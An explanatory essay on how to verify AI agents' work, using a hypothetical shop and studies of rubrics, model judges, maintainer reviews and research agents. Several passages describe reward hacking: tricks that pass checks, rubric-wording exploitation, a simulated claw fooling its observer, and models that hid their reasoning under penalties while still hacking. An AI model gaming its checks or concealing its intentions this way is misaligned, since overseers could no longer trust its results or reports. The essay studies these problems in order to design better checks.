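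Rewarding an agent for honestly reporting failure can't make up for a weak check. If tricks pass the check 10% of the time, a reward of 0.2 for an honest report works for any task the agent has more than a 20% chance of completing. But if tricks pass 60% of the time, that reward has to be above 0.6, and the agent will give up on tasks it could complete half the time.

Penalizing detected cheating helps. If a trick earns 1 point the 60% of the time it passes and loses 2 points the 40% of the time it is caught, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and a small reward for honesty is enough again. But the verifier must then distinguish a trick from an honest mistake. If it does this by reading the model's reasoning, the penalty may train the model to hide its intentions. Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models trained this way concealed their reasoning and kept hacking.

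### Samples judged by people

A clerk who phones customers can discover that the check itself is wrong, but repeating the check won't reveal this. Krentsel and colleagues point out that additional AI reviewers have the same limitation if they work from the same incomplete requirements. They may find ordinary errors, but they have no new evidence about what the customer wanted.

If a share g of the accepted attempts are false passes, a random sample of n contains at least one with probability

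1 − (1 − g)^n

If a trick appears in 2% of accepted attempts, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one case. The chance drops below 10% if the trick appears in only 0.1% of them. Checking a sample is therefore likely to reveal common tricks but often misses rare ones, even though a rare trick may do the most harm.

People can also be fooled. In an early experiment that Rogero mentions, a simulated claw was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it. The human observer thought it had succeeded, because it looked that way from the only view the observer had. The shop's clerk has better evidence, because the customer knows whether her lamp works and the agent's messages can't change that.

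### Why the objection narrows the argument

The objection shows that an agent can pass a check without achieving the goal, and that training can make this more common, but not that the shop would do better without a check. The shop would then have to rely on the agent's report, which is also only a sign of success and is usually easier to produce than a payment record. If training rewarded convincing reports instead of verified refunds, the agent would have even less reason to issue refunds. The evidence of reward hacking came from better checks, such as ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests and reviews of agents' attempts.

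A verifiable success condition is not enough on its own, and training on a check can be worse than not using it at all, as when a bonus for closing tickets draws a clerk away from her customers. How hard a developer can safely optimize depends on how much the check leaves out and how easily the agent can exploit the omission. A developer can optimize heavily against a complete test of an 8-bit adder, but only lightly against the number of closed tickets, because the agent can close any ticket without helping anyone.

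For order 1182, the shop can safely use its script to mark the task as failed if the refund never reached the customer. It has less reason to treat a pass as proof that she got what she wanted, and even less reason to train the agent on thousands of such passes. If it does train on them, it should keep the follow-up calls out of the reward, so that it still has a check that the agent hasn't learned to pass.

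## Work whose success is hard to verify

To find out how order 1182 went, the shop can search its payment records and phone the customer. Suppose the shop's owner also wants an agent to produce a report on the market for reading lamps, a plan for selling abroad, a study of why the lamps' switches fail, and a new logo. No database entry will show whether any of these is good.

### What is missing

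Experts disagree about what makes a good report. One retailer wants every competitor's prices, while another wants two pages and a recommendation. Such disagreement is common even in fields with formal standards. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two trials in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

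With the plan, the evidence comes late, since foreign sales take years to develop and the owner has to decide now.

Checking the study can take as much work as doing it. If the agent reports that heat makes the switches fail, anyone who doubts it has to heat another batch. Reading the report is quicker, but the reader can't tell from it whether the agent measured correctly.

The logo succeeds if the owner is happy with it. She is the best judge of that, but she may not be able to describe what she likes until she sees it. She therefore can't give the agent a complete success condition in advance, and each draft helps her work out what it is.

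These problems need different remedies. More reviewers may help when experts disagree about a report, but they can't make the sales figures available sooner or decide for the owner whether she likes her logo.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits one large judgement into many small ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to grade agents that tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers worked with an author of each paper and kept dividing the criteria until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria.

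The criteria form a tree, with each branch weighted by importance. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a branch about results has weight 3 and a score of 50%, and a branch about code has weight 1 and a score of 90%, the total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 90%) / 4 = 60%. The best agent in 2025 scored 21%, which means it earned about a fifth of the weighted credit, not that it replicated a fifth of the papers.

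An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model did most of the grading. Starace and colleagues tested several such judges on human-graded attempts at five papers. They measured each judge's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false passes and false fails. Random guessing scored 0.49, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 at $66 per paper, and o1 scored 0.84 at $830 per paper.

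The rubrics made grading cheaper, but each took several weeks to write. That effort is worthwhile for a benchmark that many agents will attempt. The shop's owner wants only one market report, and she could easily spend longer writing a detailed rubric than reading the report.

### Rubrics as training rewards

A model trained with a rubric may learn to satisfy the rubric's wording. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and science questions. One model judged the answers during training, and three stronger models checked its verdicts afterwards.

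When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three stronger judges rejected many of its decisions that the model had newly met a criterion. The share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

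A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

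The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy some safety criteria just by adding a standard sentence about consulting a doctor. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence that this weighting was the cause is correlational. The judges who preferred the untrained model were language models, so people might have chosen differently.

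*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that models exploit rubrics. It proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can check and, for each remaining criterion, shows the judge only the evidence needed to assess it. These methods may make a rubric harder to exploit, but they can't add criteria that nobody thought of.

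### Blind comparison by professionals

Professionals who can't agree on a written standard may still be able to say which of two pieces of work is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

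Two professionals who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. A tie counts as half agreement with a win or a loss. Two graders who picked winners by flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so the automated grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the professionals' margin. It was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own output.

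A comparison measures preference, not whether the work is usable. A win rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous medical recommendation as the same loss. When a second group of professionals rated GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often found it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic.

The score also depends on who compares the work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses GDPval's tasks but has a small Google model pick the winners. The study's results show how often that model picks an AI system's work, so they aren't directly comparable with the professionals' verdicts.

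### Model judges calibrated on human grades

Professionals are too expensive to grade everything, so developers often have people grade a sample and measure how closely a model's grades match theirs. Anthropic recommends repeating this calibration frequently for agents that write research reports.

The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. If a judge and a person each pass 90% of attempts, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

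κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two graders agree on 91% of attempts, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Several studies report κ for judges of agents' work. *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026) test agents that operate phones, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) judges each subgoal of a task separately. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents explain what parts of a neural network do and propose ways to test their explanations.

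| Study | What the judge assessed | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Whether the agent completed the task | 0.94 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Separate subgoals | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *iOSWorld* | The agent's attempt at a phone task | At least 0.64 with each person |
| *Circuit Explainers* | Accuracy of the final answer | 0.86 |
| *Circuit Explainers* | Quality of the description | 0.75 |
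| *Circuit Explainers* | Soundness of the plan for testing it | 0.48 |

The highest figures should be read with some caution. In *iPrefBench*, only one person graded each attempt, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted ambiguous cases as agreement. The lowest figure is the most relevant to hard-to-verify work, because judging a plan takes more than checking whether something happened. People also agreed less with each other about the plans, so a better judge might not score much higher.

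Even a fairly accurate judge can rank agents incorrectly. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tested judges on 931 attempts, found that misjudging 10% to 15% of them can change the agents' ranking substantially. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges may prefer longer attempts or overlook a tool call with the wrong details. A judge that can inspect the environment might catch more of these errors, and *AJ-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for such judges.

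### Acceptance by the person who asked

The simplest substitute is to count the work as done when the person who asked for it accepts it. For the logo, acceptance is the success condition. For the market report, acceptance shows only that the owner was satisfied when she read it. She may accept a confident report that is wrong, or reject a correct one because she dislikes its advice.

Acceptance is also weak evidence of success if nobody checked the work closely. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on record for 44.3% of a small sample of 230 coding-agent changes that software projects had accepted. Somebody may have read those changes without leaving a record, but acceptance alone doesn't show that anyone did.

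### Code that passes its tests

In software, we can compare an automatic check with the judgement of the people responsible for the work. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the changes addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified in three projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

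The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed those tests.

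The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting changes were that some didn't fix the fault, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Ideally, the tests would have caught the first two problems, but they weren't designed to measure the third. The gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments was about as large when METR counted any change that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so fussiness about finishing touches doesn't explain it.

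METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. A human developer usually gets comments and revises, whereas each agent had one attempt. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and newer models may do better. The gap seemed to be growing by about 10 points a year, but this trend largely disappeared when METR included only the models that led the field at their release.

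In METR's 2025 comparison, code that passed its tests very rarely passed a manual review. The comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The human versions of the code changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The earlier result may have been worse because larger changes have more chances to go wrong in ways that tests don't measure, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

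### Research that its original authors rejected

Open-ended research may have no test to pass. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments.

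The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers mainly criticised the agents' judgement. The agents had relied on hand-picked or artificial data and didn't justify their choices. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both papers were also hard to read. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, and each left more than half of its model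 budget unspent.

The agents had access to AI reviewers but made little use of their advice. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewers never returned an "accept" verdict, and they raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. So a verifier's correct verdict may not help if the agent doesn't know how to act on it. The verdicts also don't show that the AI reviewers were accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

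Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with claims that would have been easier to publish and gave them up when the evidence went against them. Their failure therefore differed from that of an agent that tricks its check, and stricter monitoring wouldn't have fixed it. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and would have been rejected without review, a problem that a simple script would have fixed.

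The study covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the study's organizers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But when the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, most of the same faults appeared, although that agent found realistic data.

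### A useful market report

An agent told to "write a useful market report" knows almost nothing about what would make it useful. The owner can improve the instruction by adding that the report should help her choose one reading lamp to stock next year. She can then list parts of a useful report that somebody can check. For research agents, Anthropic suggests checking whether sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts, and whether the sources are good. The rest of the table extends these checks.

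| Part | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A model opens each cited source and looks for the claim, and a person repeats this for ten figures | The source is mistaken |
| Coverage | The report gives the price, warranty and delivery time of the five best-selling lamps | A lamp that came out last week is better than all five |
| Source quality | Prices come from the sellers' own pages and are less than a month old | Most customers pay a discounted price |
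| Arithmetic | A script recalculates every total | The totals don't matter to the decision |
| Advice | The report recommends one lamp, estimates its profit and names a fact that would change the advice | The advice is bad |
| Relevance | A reviewer marks paragraphs that don't affect the choice | The reviewer overlooks why a paragraph matters |

The relevance check gives the agent a reason to leave things out, which the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied rarely did. The spot check on figures can miss errors. If three of the report's 40 figures are wrong, checking ten at random has only about a 59% chance of finding any of them.

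A report can pass every check and still recommend the wrong lamp to the owner. It might choose the most profitable one, which has a glass shade, even though the shop's records show that half of all returned lamps broke in the post. The owner can add a criterion about breakages, but the next report may miss something else. The checks also don't measure whether the agent noticed the most important question, weighed the evidence properly or told her anything new.

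She can learn a little more by writing down, before and after reading the report, which lamp she would choose. If her choice changes, the report influenced her, but that doesn't show that it should have. A retail expert could compare the report with a human analyst's without knowing which is which. Next year's sales will provide further evidence, though they also depend on fashion, the weather and what competitors do.

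### Verify, sample or direct

Under contract-first decomposition, the owner could delegate only the parts of the report that somebody can verify. The best reason for this policy is that she can't correct failures she can't recognize. If good and bad plans look the same to her, she also can't learn which agent to trust. A model judge will accept many failures if good plans are rare. But the policy excludes some of the most valuable work, and it may lead her to ask for whatever is easy to check, such as a table of prices, when she needs advice.

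People who would delegate more and review samples can reply that nobody verifies human work so strictly. Professionals in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and METR's maintainers would have turned away a third of the human changes that their projects had accepted. Reviewing can also be much quicker than doing. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and that reviewing a model's work took 109. If a person reviews the work and redoes it whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is

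M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. Since M is only a few minutes, delegating saves time once w exceeds about 28%. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the total was about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. At 80% it would be about 194 minutes, less than half the original time. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad piece of work, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

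Reviewing only a sample saves more time, but it works only when there are many similar pieces of work and the shop can still correct mistakes. The owner can read 50 of 500 product descriptions and have the agent rewrite the rest if too many are wrong. She can't do this with a plan for selling abroad, because she will probably make only one.

Keeping a person in charge of the direction makes most sense when an early choice determines the value of everything after it. The research agents made their worst decisions in the first hours, and the human experts could only reject the results at the end. An expert who had looked at the experiments on the first day might have told them to find better data. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but supervisors usually work this way with inexperienced researchers. It takes up the expert's time, however, and someone who approves each step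 without reading it adds little but delay.

The choice between these policies should depend on what a mistake costs and whether the shop can undo it. If errors in product descriptions cost the shop an average of 20 cents per description, paying a clerk $2 to read each one would be wasteful, and reading a sample is enough. But suppose the market report will decide a large order and has a 10% chance of causing an $8,000 loss, which makes the expected loss $800. An $86 review, the average cost in GDPval, is then worthwhile if it happens before the shop orders the lamps and would prevent more than about 11% of such losses. For a long lease on a foreign warehouse, which the shop can't cancel, the owner should choose the questions and make the decision herself, and use the agent to gather facts she can check.

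The shop can sometimes pay to make a decision easier to undo. Ordering 50 lamps before ordering 1,000 may cost more per lamp, but it limits the loss and produces sales figures within weeks. Likewise, the agent can draw twenty versions of the logo without supervision, because a bad drawing does almost no harm, but the owner should approve one before the shop prints it on 10,000 boxes.
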